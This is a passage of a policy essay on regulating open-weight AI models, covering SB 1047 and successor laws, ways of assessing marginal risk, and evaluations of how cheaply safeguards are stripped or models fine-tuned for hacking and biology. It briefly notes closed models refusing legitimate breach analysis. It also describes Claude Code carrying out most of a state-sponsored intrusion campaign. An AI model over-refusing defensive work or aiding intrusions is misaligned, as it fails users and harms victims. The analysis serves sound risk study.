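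Four days earlier, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had made the legal case for this reading in a letter to Senator Wiener. The June text required developers to be able to shut down "a covered model" and mentioned the developer's control only for derivatives. The firm concluded that the duty applied to every covered model, including those already released.

That reading was plausible because the clause was badly drafted. The opposing reading was at least as good, because an exact copy was itself a derivative, so the duty did not cover a copy on a stranger's computer. The committee had also written that the open-source community could "rest easy" because the models it downloaded would contain no permanent kill switch. Brookings judged the text ambiguous but noted that earlier versions had clearly limited the duty to models under the developer's control.

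The August amendments also added the words "controlled by a developer" to "a covered model", which made clear that the shutdown clause did not ban open models. Bengio (2024) wrote in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* that this exception was meant to let open-source developers comply.

Andreessen Horowitz also warned that hackers could exploit a kill switch, as they can exploit a back door in encryption. The committee had largely dealt with this by letting developers put the shutdown mechanism in the hardware that ran the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already shut it down by turning them off.

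The bill did require operators of very large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer that used enough computing power to train a covered model. This requirement would not have affected a startup running a modified open model on a few rented processors.

The final bill was less strict with developers of open-weight models than with developers of closed ones on this one duty. Mowshowitz points out that this exception could be dangerous, since the copies nobody can shut down may be the ones that most need shutting down.

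### Liability for a stranger's modifications

Li also objected that the bill held both the original developer and the person responsible liable for misuse, even though no developer can predict every use of its model. Andrew Ng, who founded the research group Google Brain, wrote in *Blenders Versus Bombs* that a developer might be liable if someone used its model to cause $500 million in damage, and that no developer could guarantee this would never happen. The California Chamber of Commerce complained in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* that liability would apply even if a third party had "jailbroken" the model, meaning tricked it into ignoring its safeguards.

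Under the bill, another person's crime would not automatically excuse the developer. An early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed, even counted dangerous capabilities that appeared only after fine-tuning.

The bill never required a guarantee of safety. Its earlier standard was "reasonable assurance", which the text said did not mean certainty, and its final standard was reasonable care. A developer that had tested its model properly, including with the safeguards removed, and found no serious danger would not have violated the bill merely because an attacker later found an unforeseen way to misuse it.

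The reply offers less reassurance to a developer whose tests do find a danger. A company hosting its model could show reasonable care by adding filters and monitoring users, but a developer that releases the weights can't rely on either, so reasonable care might mean not publishing them. Brookings acknowledged that the bill made open release harder to this extent, but added that ordinary negligence law might already do the same.

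The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* raises a related legal objection, that the bill's liability rules were incompatible with how programmers have shared open-source software for decades. Such software normally comes with a license that disclaims the author's warranty and liability, and the bill would have overridden that disclaimer for violations of the duties it imposed. The override would matter to someone who downloads the software, but less to the victim of an attack, who never agreed to the license and so wouldn't normally be bound by the disclaimer.

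| Claim about SB 1047 | June 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must be able to shut down copies they have released | Arguable | False |
| Developers must guarantee that nobody will misuse a model | False | False |
| The original developer can be liable after someone else modifies the model | True, if it broke its duties | True, if it broke its duties |
| A startup that makes a small change to a covered model takes on a developer's duties | False | False |
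| A developer could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse | False, though a knowing lie in a certification could be perjury | False; no perjury provision |

### Regulating uses instead of models

Ng argued more broadly that legislators should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology. In TIME, he compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that rules for each product make more sense than one rule for motors. Fortune (2024) listed Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, among the bill's opponents, who objected to its focus on models rather than on how people use them.

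Andreessen Horowitz added that federal law already makes it a crime to build a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a large cyberattack. An open-source developer's essay, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), proposed regulating AI in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure instead.

Rules on how a model is used work well when a known business deploys it. A regulator can inspect a hospital's diagnostic software, for example, and fine the hospital. These rules work less well against a man planning to poison a reservoir, because the regulator can't inspect his laptop and a further penalty is unlikely to deter someone who has already accepted the risk of a life sentence. If a model would help him substantially, the decision to release its weights may be the last point at which a rule about the model could make a difference.

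The motor comparison also fails for technologies that are dangerous before anyone has built a product from them. The United States restricts who may possess anthrax bacteria and certain other pathogens, without waiting to see what each owner does with them. The main question is whether a particular model is more like a motor or a pathogen. Ng's argument seems right for a model that adds little to what an attacker could already do, but it doesn't show that every future model will be like that.

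Li also complained that SB 1047 ignored bias and deepfakes. It did, but it left existing laws on such harms in place.

### Small developers, research and competition

The bill's $100 million threshold applied to the cost of the computing power used to train a single model. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the threshold offered startups little protection, since many AI startups, including several that it funds, had raised well over that amount to pay for training. But a startup that had raised $150 million and spent it on salaries, data and a dozen training runs could easily have stayed below the threshold.

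The firm also said the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". This was right, because the June text set a minimum number of operations for fine-tuning but no minimum cost. Those operations would have cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, but the price was likely to fall, so the $10 million minimum added in August was a good response. The firm was wrong to say that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The definition of "developer" excluded people who made smaller changes, though derivatives did affect the original developer's duties.

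Companies above the threshold would have had to pay for a yearly audit. Mowshowitz cited a prediction market that gave an 81% chance of an audit being available for less than $500,000, or 0.5% of the $100 million minimum spending on computing power. He described the market as very lightly traded, so the estimate is weak evidence, but an audit would have had to cost many times more to affect the decision to train such a model.

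Concerns about SB 1047's indirect effects are harder to dismiss. Li pointed out that students and academic researchers depend on open-weight models that they could never afford to train. Meta and IBM's AI Alliance reported in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that people had downloaded Llama 3 more than a million times and uploaded over 600 models derived from it. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which all work on or host open models, sent Wiener joint comments in August 2024 about the bill's effects on open-source development.

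The bill would have placed no duties on these students or small companies, and several of its defenders made only that point. But if Meta had withheld a model because of the bill, everyone who would have built on it would have lost something. Mowshowitz accepts this and says developers shouldn't release a model if they can't do so with reasonable care. Some researchers agreed. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, which came partly from people who work with open models daily, acknowledged that releasing some future models might carry more risk than benefit.

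Open models also provide competition. They give customers an alternative to paying OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which benefits even people who never use an open model, because it holds prices down. A rule that deterred open releases would transfer some of this benefit to the closed companies, even if it applied the same standard to every developer.

### When liability deters a careful developer

The most serious objection to SB 1047 that remains after the August amendments is that a developer could do everything right and still be held liable, because juries sometimes blame careful people after a disaster. SB 1047 capped the fine at a share of the model's computing cost, but it didn't cap damages, and neither does ordinary negligence law. A developer that hosts its model can fix a weakness it discovers after release, while one that releases the weights remains exposed to liability for as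 long as the copies are useful.

Suppose a careful developer worth $10 billion publishes a model. Each year there is a 0.2% chance that someone uses it in an attack costing $100 billion, and a 25% chance that a jury then wrongly finds the developer careless. The developer's expected loss is:

0.2% × 25% × $10 billion = $5 million a year

The developer would expect to lose $1.25 million if it hosted the model and fixed the weakness after three months, but about $25 million if the weights were public and attackers found them useful for five years.

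Now suppose that releasing the weights is worth $20 million to the developer, mostly from free improvements by outsiders, and $2 billion to everyone else. The expected damage from attacks over five years is about $1 billion, so society would gain roughly $1 billion. The developer would still refuse to release them, as open-source advocates fear, because its $25 million cost would exceed its $20 million benefit.

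If the release were worth $40 million to the developer and only $500 million to everyone else, the result would be the reverse. The developer would publish even though the expected loss to society would be about $460 million. Its liability is unlimited in theory, but it can pay no more than the $10 billion it is worth, which would cover only a small part of the harm.

| Value to the developer | Value to everyone else | Expected damage | Best for society | Developer's choice |
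|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $2 billion | $1 billion | Release | Withhold |
| $40 million | $500 million | $1 billion | Withhold | Release |

Liability can therefore block good releases and allow bad ones. A cap on damages would help in the first case and make no difference in the second, unless it changed another developer's decision. But if releasing a model was worth only $10 million to its developer and $500 million to others, a low enough cap would lead the developer to make a harmful release that it would otherwise have correctly refused.

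Weil conceded in 2024 that SB 1047 might substantially inhibit open-source development, but thought the risk justified it. He argued that the law should require developers to restrict access to a model unless they can be confident that it lacks the capacity to cause enormous damage if misused. Bengio supported caution with an example of a smaller harm. People were using an open model to generate child sexual abuse images on a massive scale, against the developer's terms, and nobody could recall the model.

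Weil's argument is convincing when a developer's own tests show that its model would greatly help a poisoner. It is much weaker if "safety cannot be shown" means only that nobody has proved the model harmless. No test can cover every future modification, so requiring proof would stop nearly all open releases of capable models. SB 1047 didn't require proof, because its ban applied only to models that posed an unreasonable risk.

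A better rule would specify which precautions are sufficient. It could require developers to fine-tune the model for harmful tasks, as an attacker would, and to offer it as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights. A developer that passed an independent review of both steps and carried substantial insurance could receive a cap on damages. Illinois's SB 3444 offers developers far more protection on much easier terms. Its liability shield could also apply to open releases, and it requires no insurance.

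### What current rules say about open weights

SB 53 has no derivative-model rule, no shutdown duty and no exemption for open weights. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, so a developer of an open frontier model must publish a transparency report. The developer's risk assessment should include attacks by people who modify the model, because the law's test is whether the developer's deployment would materially contribute to a catastrophe. The amended RAISE Act follows the same approach.

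A company that modifies someone else's open model becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 only if it uses enough computing power itself. It could spend $40 million removing a frontier model's safeguards and training it to attack computer networks, and still have no duties under the act. The original developer mostly had to describe its own plans before the release. Victims would have to sue either company under ordinary negligence law.

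The EU's AI Act doesn't require providers of some open models to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. To qualify, providers must publish the weights, information about the model's design and a license allowing free use and modification. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. A model like GLM-5 could therefore qualify, unless the Commission designated it as posing systemic risk, but Llama 3.1 405B exceeds that threshold.

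Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the modified version if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or roughly $18 million at $2 per GPU-hour. This threshold is close to the 25% one that California abandoned, and it has the same weakness, because removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

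The EU's new Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university group that publishes a model for free should therefore be exempt. It is less clear whether a large company that gives a model away to attract customers to its other products is acting commercially. If a business builds a free model into a product and sells it, the victim can claim against that business.

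Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others counts as its manufacturer. Because this rule depends on how the change affects the product, it suits modifications that need little compute much better than a compute threshold does. However, a claim against an anonymous uploader is worth very little.

| Rule | Special treatment for open weights | When a modifier becomes responsible |
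|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No duty to shut down copies outside the developer's control | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| SB 53 | None | When it has itself used more than 10^26 operations |
| EU AI Act | Exempt from some documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk | More than a third of the original compute |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Non-commercial open software is exempt | When it substantially modifies the product and supplies it |

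The 2026 federal bills differ mainly in when the government can act. Under the original FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop distributing a dangerous open model, but the order wouldn't affect copies already on other people's computers. The same is true of a court order under Anthropic's draft. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would provide for testing before anyone uses a model. Both measures would come early enough to work.

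The AI Kill Switch Act is the least suited to open-weight models. It covers companies that offer their technology through a hosted service or similar means, so it might not cover a developer that only publishes weights. Even if it did, a shutdown order would accomplish little after the first day of downloads.

### The conflict-of-interest charge

Critics of these proposals say the large closed laboratories are asking for rules that would hurt their cheaper competitors. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine but that the companies are also commercially vulnerable. He said governments shouldn't let them form "a safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found it suspicious that American companies were asking to slow AI development just as Chinese open-weight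 models were undercutting their prices. Axios had reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning Washington about powerful Chinese open models.

The charge is a good reason to check the companies' evidence, but it doesn't show that the evidence is wrong. It also fits the SB 1047 debate poorly. OpenAI and Google opposed that bill along with Meta and Amazon, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic did get the bill changed, but the main change made it less strict for everyone by limiting the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred.

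The other side had interests too. Andreessen Horowitz wrote in its letter that it was a leading investor in open-source AI developers. Meta had built much of its AI strategy around releasing Llama. Bengio's article carried a note that Senator Wiener's office had helped arrange the article.

Looking at what a rule requires is more useful than looking at who supports it. Requiring every developer to test whether its models help with biological weapons, and to publish the results, gives closed companies no special advantage, but requiring every developer to be able to recall its model would exclude open developers even if their models were harmless. Licensing falls between the two. An agency could apply the same test to everyone, but if it relied on the largest laboratories to design the test, the result might be one that only a hosted service could pass.

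### Developers outside the law's reach

Many leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and an American state has little power over a developer with no staff or assets in the United States. California could fine such a company $1 million and never collect it. Andreessen Horowitz also argued that SB 1047 had a legal problem because it didn't require any connection between a developer and California, and courts presume that a state's laws don't apply outside its borders. New York's amended RAISE Act avoids this objection by requiring a connection to the state.

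If American developers withhold a capability that a Chinese company then publishes, the main effect may be that American startups build on the Chinese model. The benefit of withholding it is the delay before it becomes openly available. A September 2026 Mozilla estimate, reported by Tom's Hardware, put open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Four months could help a government that was patching software or screening DNA orders, but even a permanent ban on American open releases would delay access no longer than that if foreign developers stayed that close behind.

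Weil drew the opposite conclusion from the argument about China. He thought it made no sense for the United States to justify public spending on AI as a race against China while giving China free access to some of the best American models. His argument is persuasive only when the American model is ahead, because withholding it denies China very little once a comparable Chinese model is available.

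Governments have some power over the companies that rent out computing power or distribute models. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, including foreign developers renting American processors. SB 53 dropped that requirement. A law could also make American cloud companies and model-sharing platforms stop offering a foreign model that had failed a government test. That would keep the model out of most businesses, though a determined attacker could still download it from a server abroad.

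The EU can put pressure on foreign companies that want European customers. Under the AI Act, a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before it sells a general-purpose model, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. The Product Liability Directive lets victims claim against the importer of a foreign product. Neither rule helps much when someone downloads free weights directly from a foreign website, because there is no importer and the developer may not care about losing European sales.

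## Judging whether open weights add to the risk

Free weights from a foreign website may give attackers a new capability, or only a cheaper way to do something they could already do. An exemption for open-weight models does much more harm in the first case, so lawmakers need a way to estimate the marginal risk of a release.

### A method in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a method for assessing one kind of misuse at a time. The assessor first describes the threat, including who would attack and with what resources, then the risk that exists without open models and the defenses already in place. The assessor next looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answer.

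They tried the method on two kinds of misuse and got opposite results.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making sexual images of real people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states automate the search for flaws | Individuals or online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already use automated search tools | Photo editors and face-swapping programs already make such images |
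| Existing defenses | Layered security, and rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms take down known images |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of an attacker succeeding with an open model | Vast numbers of images, some from models tailored to one victim |
| Ease of defense | Defenders can use the same tools and know their own systems better | Hard, because the models run on a laptop or phone |
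| Main assumption | Better models will not greatly favor attackers | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
| Added risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Whether open weights add to the risk depends on what the assessor compares the open model with. A model that only repeats what is in an encyclopedia adds no risk compared with the internet, but it may add some compared with a hosted chatbot that refuses the same question. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that the hosted chatbot is safe, since its filters can fail too.

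They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps. Only one, on computer-generated child sexual abuse material, covered all six. The studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons gave no evidence of added risk. The biological study, for instance, clearly described its attackers as people without training, but it didn't discuss how well they would do without a model or compare the model's answers with what they could find online.

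Kapoor and colleagues said that these gaps don't make the studies wrong. They found that nobody had properly measured the added risk, not that it was small, though advocates of open models sometimes treat the two as the same.

### How small additions accumulate

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the method doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, and doesn't make developers and platforms work together.

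The method can also miss risk that builds up over successive releases. Suppose each new open model raises the yearly chance of a successful attack by 10% compared with the best open model before it. A regulator who objects only to increases above 20% would approve every release. After ten releases, the chance would be about 2.6 times (1.1^10) what it was at the start.

The obvious remedy is to measure each model against a fixed starting point as well as against its latest rival. OpenAI's "High" level in biology uses the tools of 2021 as its fixed baseline. SB 53 does so in part, because its exclusion for public information doesn't treat what other foundation models reveal as public. But a fixed baseline can attribute to a new model capabilities that people already have and would keep if the model were withheld, so a regulator needs both measurements.

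Assessors also need to recheck their assumptions as models improve. The low rating for software flaws was based on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, a newer model from Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. To give the same rating today, an assessor would probably have to explain why defenders would be quicker.

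### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can assess the danger of later modifications by making them itself before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

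In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, and let the biology version search the web. They assumed an attacker with good technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

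In biology, the altered model did worse than o3 on every in-house test except one, where it led by a point. On tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also did worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, and the company published the weights.

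The experiment is much better evidence than a test of the released version, because a determined attacker wouldn't use that version. But Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open models in the same way, so they probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead of them, a bias against OpenAI's own model.

But the comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI had placed o3 below High, yet o3 had outscored most virologists on written questions. By the time it released gpt-oss, OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The finding was therefore that an attacker could bring gpt-oss close to a level just below the High threshold, which OpenAI had set itself.

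No compute threshold would have required the test. Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10^24 operations, about half the EU's threshold and a twentieth of California's.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) reports from tests of several open models that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards. Refusals are therefore a poor defense for open-weight models, so some researchers have tried to keep models from learning the dangerous material.

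*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes the main experiment, in which researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about such threats and did as well as the others on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood.

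Training a model of that size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, by the formula used earlier. That is roughly nine processor-hours, or less than $20 at $2 an hour. The obstacle for an attacker is therefore finding and recognizing the right text, rather than paying for the computing. This should hold back a novice more than a trained biologist. The experiment did not test an attacker with the budget OpenAI imagined.

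A more serious limit is that filtering only affects what a model learns in training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool or by giving the model a paper to explain. Wallace and colleagues gave their altered model a web browser for that reason.

A mild filter may also achieve very little. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it cut several biology data sets roughly in half, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect when they compared the model with o4-mini, which had no such cut. This is unsurprising, because a fact that appears in a thousand documents would still appear in about 500 after the cut. Hacking is probably harder to filter than biology, because training a model on how programs work already gives it much of the ability to break them.

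### Government tests of open models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have both tested leading open-weight models. In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was the most capable Chinese model at the time but less capable than the leading American ones.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026. It was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It was well behind the best hosted models. On a test of writing attacks on known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it scored 21%, against 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

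UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed on average 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. GLM-5.2 had completed 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

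That single success matters more for a harm threshold than the averages do, because an attacker can try ten times. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one attempt costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against $85 with the closed models they resembled. But the simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had put in a route for the attacker to find. The test shows that an open model with initial access can sometimes break into a small, badly defended network by itself, but it isn't evidence that the model could do $1 billion of damage.

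The evidence on biology is thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but its test did not measure whether the answers were right. RAND found that the open models it tested were quite comparable to frontier models, but stressed that information is one small step toward an attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Steph Guerra, who leads the work at RAND, said it was really hard to test the risk across that whole path.

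### How far open models lag

| Measurement | Ability | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 in June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| UK AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
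| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's four-month figure comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The test is generous to open models, because a model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of the statistical resamples. If it needed a higher score outright, the lag would be six months.

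Epoch AI also says its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and companies with closed models don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest, though it describes its data as imperfect.

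UK AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks that each need a specific skill, and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks with many steps. The institute regards the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps the institute has seen. It cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match them as quickly.

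Measurements differ on whether the gap between open-weight and closed models is closing. UK AISI's figure for hacking fell between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch AI's figure for general capability rose by a month. Both figures are well under a year.

None of them covers biological or chemical weapons, which are the first route to catastrophe listed in SB 53. UK AISI tested only hacking and says its results don't support conclusions about other capabilities. Legislators would therefore be guessing if they applied the figure of four months to knowledge of pathogens.

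### What a short gap means for a law

Suppose a hosted model acquires a dangerous hacking ability in January. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind hosted ones, a model with that ability may be free for anyone to download by some point between May and August. Illinois will require an audit only once a year, so this could happen before an auditor has examined the hosted model. A rule that binds only the most advanced developers therefore protects the public for only a few months unless it also covers the developers that trail them. Efficiency gains help keep those developers below the compute thresholds.

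The delay still has some value, which a simple sum can show:

value of delay = yearly chance of an attack × harm × months of delay ÷ 12

If a public model would create a 1% yearly chance of an attack costing $100 billion, a four-month delay prevents about $333 million in expected harm, and a seven-month delay about $583 million. UK AISI describes the gap as a window for defenders to prepare. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, went further, writing that the balance between offense and defense was about to change. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, but he was drawing on UK AISI's measurements here.

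The same calculation supports open release. If a foreign company will publish an equally capable model in four months anyway, an American developer that publishes today adds only those four months of danger. A shorter gap reduces the harm of an open release and the benefit of a restriction by the same amount. If an equally capable model is already available to download, the release adds almost no danger. OpenAI relied partly on this argument for gpt-oss, since another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of its biology tests.

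The argument is sound for a model that merely matches what is already public, but weaker when the rival model is only a prediction. Two developers could each publish now because each expects the other to publish in four months. Each would count itself responsible for $333 million of expected harm, though together they had created a risk of $1 billion a year that might otherwise have come later or not at all. Their reasoning resembles a negligence defendant's excuse that a competitor's chatbot would have helped the attacker too.

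It also matters whether the rival model is open, because a hosted model's capabilities are available only on the company's terms. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", then banned and reported the accounts. If those people had been running an open model on their own computers, its developer would not have seen what they were doing.

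A developer can also briefly delay a release on its own. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is long enough to warn the makers of some vulnerable software, but a hospital might need much longer to install the fixes.

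### What defenders gain

Defenders can use open models too, and the best evidence is the Hugging Face breach. When the company's staff investigated what OpenAI's agents had done, leading closed models refused to help analyze the attack code because their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack. CBS News reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models instead. One was GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

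The model was useful here because it lacked safeguards, which is also what worries regulators. A defender also has good reasons not to send details of a breach to an outside company, and an open model can run on the defender's own machines. UK AISI adds that an open model's provider can't change or withdraw it, and that some safety research, including the institute's own, needs access to the weights.

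Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. The Firefox result supports his point, because the attacks came from fixes that had not yet reached users. An open model helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, but defenders then have to wait for millions of people to update their software.

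More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They accepted that the risks were "real and distinct" but said defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Many of these companies profit from open models in some way, and their letter does not measure the defensive benefit. No study seems to have counted how many attacks open models have prevented, so the claim that they help defenders rests on a good argument and one well-documented case.

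A company that keeps its weights closed could provide part of this benefit by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version of its model. That would have helped Hugging Face if it had already been approved, but it would do little for a small, unvetted firm. The defensive argument is also weaker in biology. A programmer can fix a software flaw within hours of finding it, but a vaccine takes months to develop and produce, so giving everyone the same biology model probably helps attackers more than defenders.

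### The evidence to ask for

Before adding an exemption for open weights, a legislator should ask for tests of the model after a serious attempt to make it dangerous. The testers should make the same attempt on rival open models, which OpenAI didn't do. They should report how much risk the model adds compared with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without any AI, and compared with the best open model already available. If only the second figure is small, the risk has built up over many releases, and exempting the latest model won't address it.

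Someone other than the developer should run the tests, with questions that the developer hasn't seen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one attempt, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISI (now CAISSI) and keeps private so that developers can't train on them. The best models answered about 67% correctly. But the trial with novices found that a score on written questions doesn't show what a person could do in a laboratory, so a claim about weapons needs a similar trial with current models.

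A legislator who wants to refuse an exemption also has three questions to answer. The first is how long it would take a developer outside the law's reach to release an equally capable open model. The estimate has to be specific to the danger in question, since an estimate for hacking can't be used for pathogens. The second is which duties an open developer could not meet, however careful it was. Kapoor and colleagues single out duties that make a developer responsible for later uses. The third is whether defenders who now rely on open models could get the same help from a hosted service, at short notice and without revealing their own secrets.

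An exemption may also exist without anyone having voted for it. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking ability covers certain closed models and so far leaves out open ones. The officials who run it should have to give evidence for that choice, as the sponsor of a written exemption would.

A legislature could reasonably decide on exemptions separately for each danger. The evidence might justify an exemption from a duty about hacking but not from one about biological weapons, or the reverse. Whatever the legislature decides, it should set a date to review the evidence. Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 within about a month of its release, so an exemption based on a comparison with the best open model can be out of date before the law takes effect.

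## Four cases taken through the laws

An exemption for open-weight models matters only if the law would otherwise apply. One way to find out is to ask the questions a lawyer would ask about particular events: whether the law covers the developer, whether the harm is large enough and of a listed kind, whether the model contributed enough to it, and what the legal consequences are.

We assume that SB 1047 as passed, SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 3444 had all been in force, and that the hosted models below took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. SB 53 and the RAISE Act share a definition of catastrophic risk, so they differ in these cases mainly in their reporting requirements.

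### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations and got into a handful. Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to attack, authorized the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to keep.

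As far as anyone knows, the harm was too small to meet the threshold in any of the four laws. Anthropic reported no injuries and gave no figure for damage. The stolen secrets may be worth a great deal, and SB 53 counts intangible property, but the victims still have their files. To count the theft as a loss, a court would have to accept that a secret loses value once a rival has a copy. If there were five successful intrusions, the losses would have to average more than $200 million, and the court would have to treat all five as one incident.

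The campaign probably doesn't fit any of the kinds listed in SB 53 either, because people supervised it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and exploiting it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The review was short, but the approval decided whether the attack went ahead, so the oversight was probably "meaningful". SB 3444 has a similar condition. Under SB 1047, human oversight only had to be "limited", which fits GTG-1002 well.

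Contribution is easy to show because Claude carried out the intrusions itself. The group worked faster than any human team could have, which weakens the argument Anthropic could make that a well-funded state group would have got in anyway.

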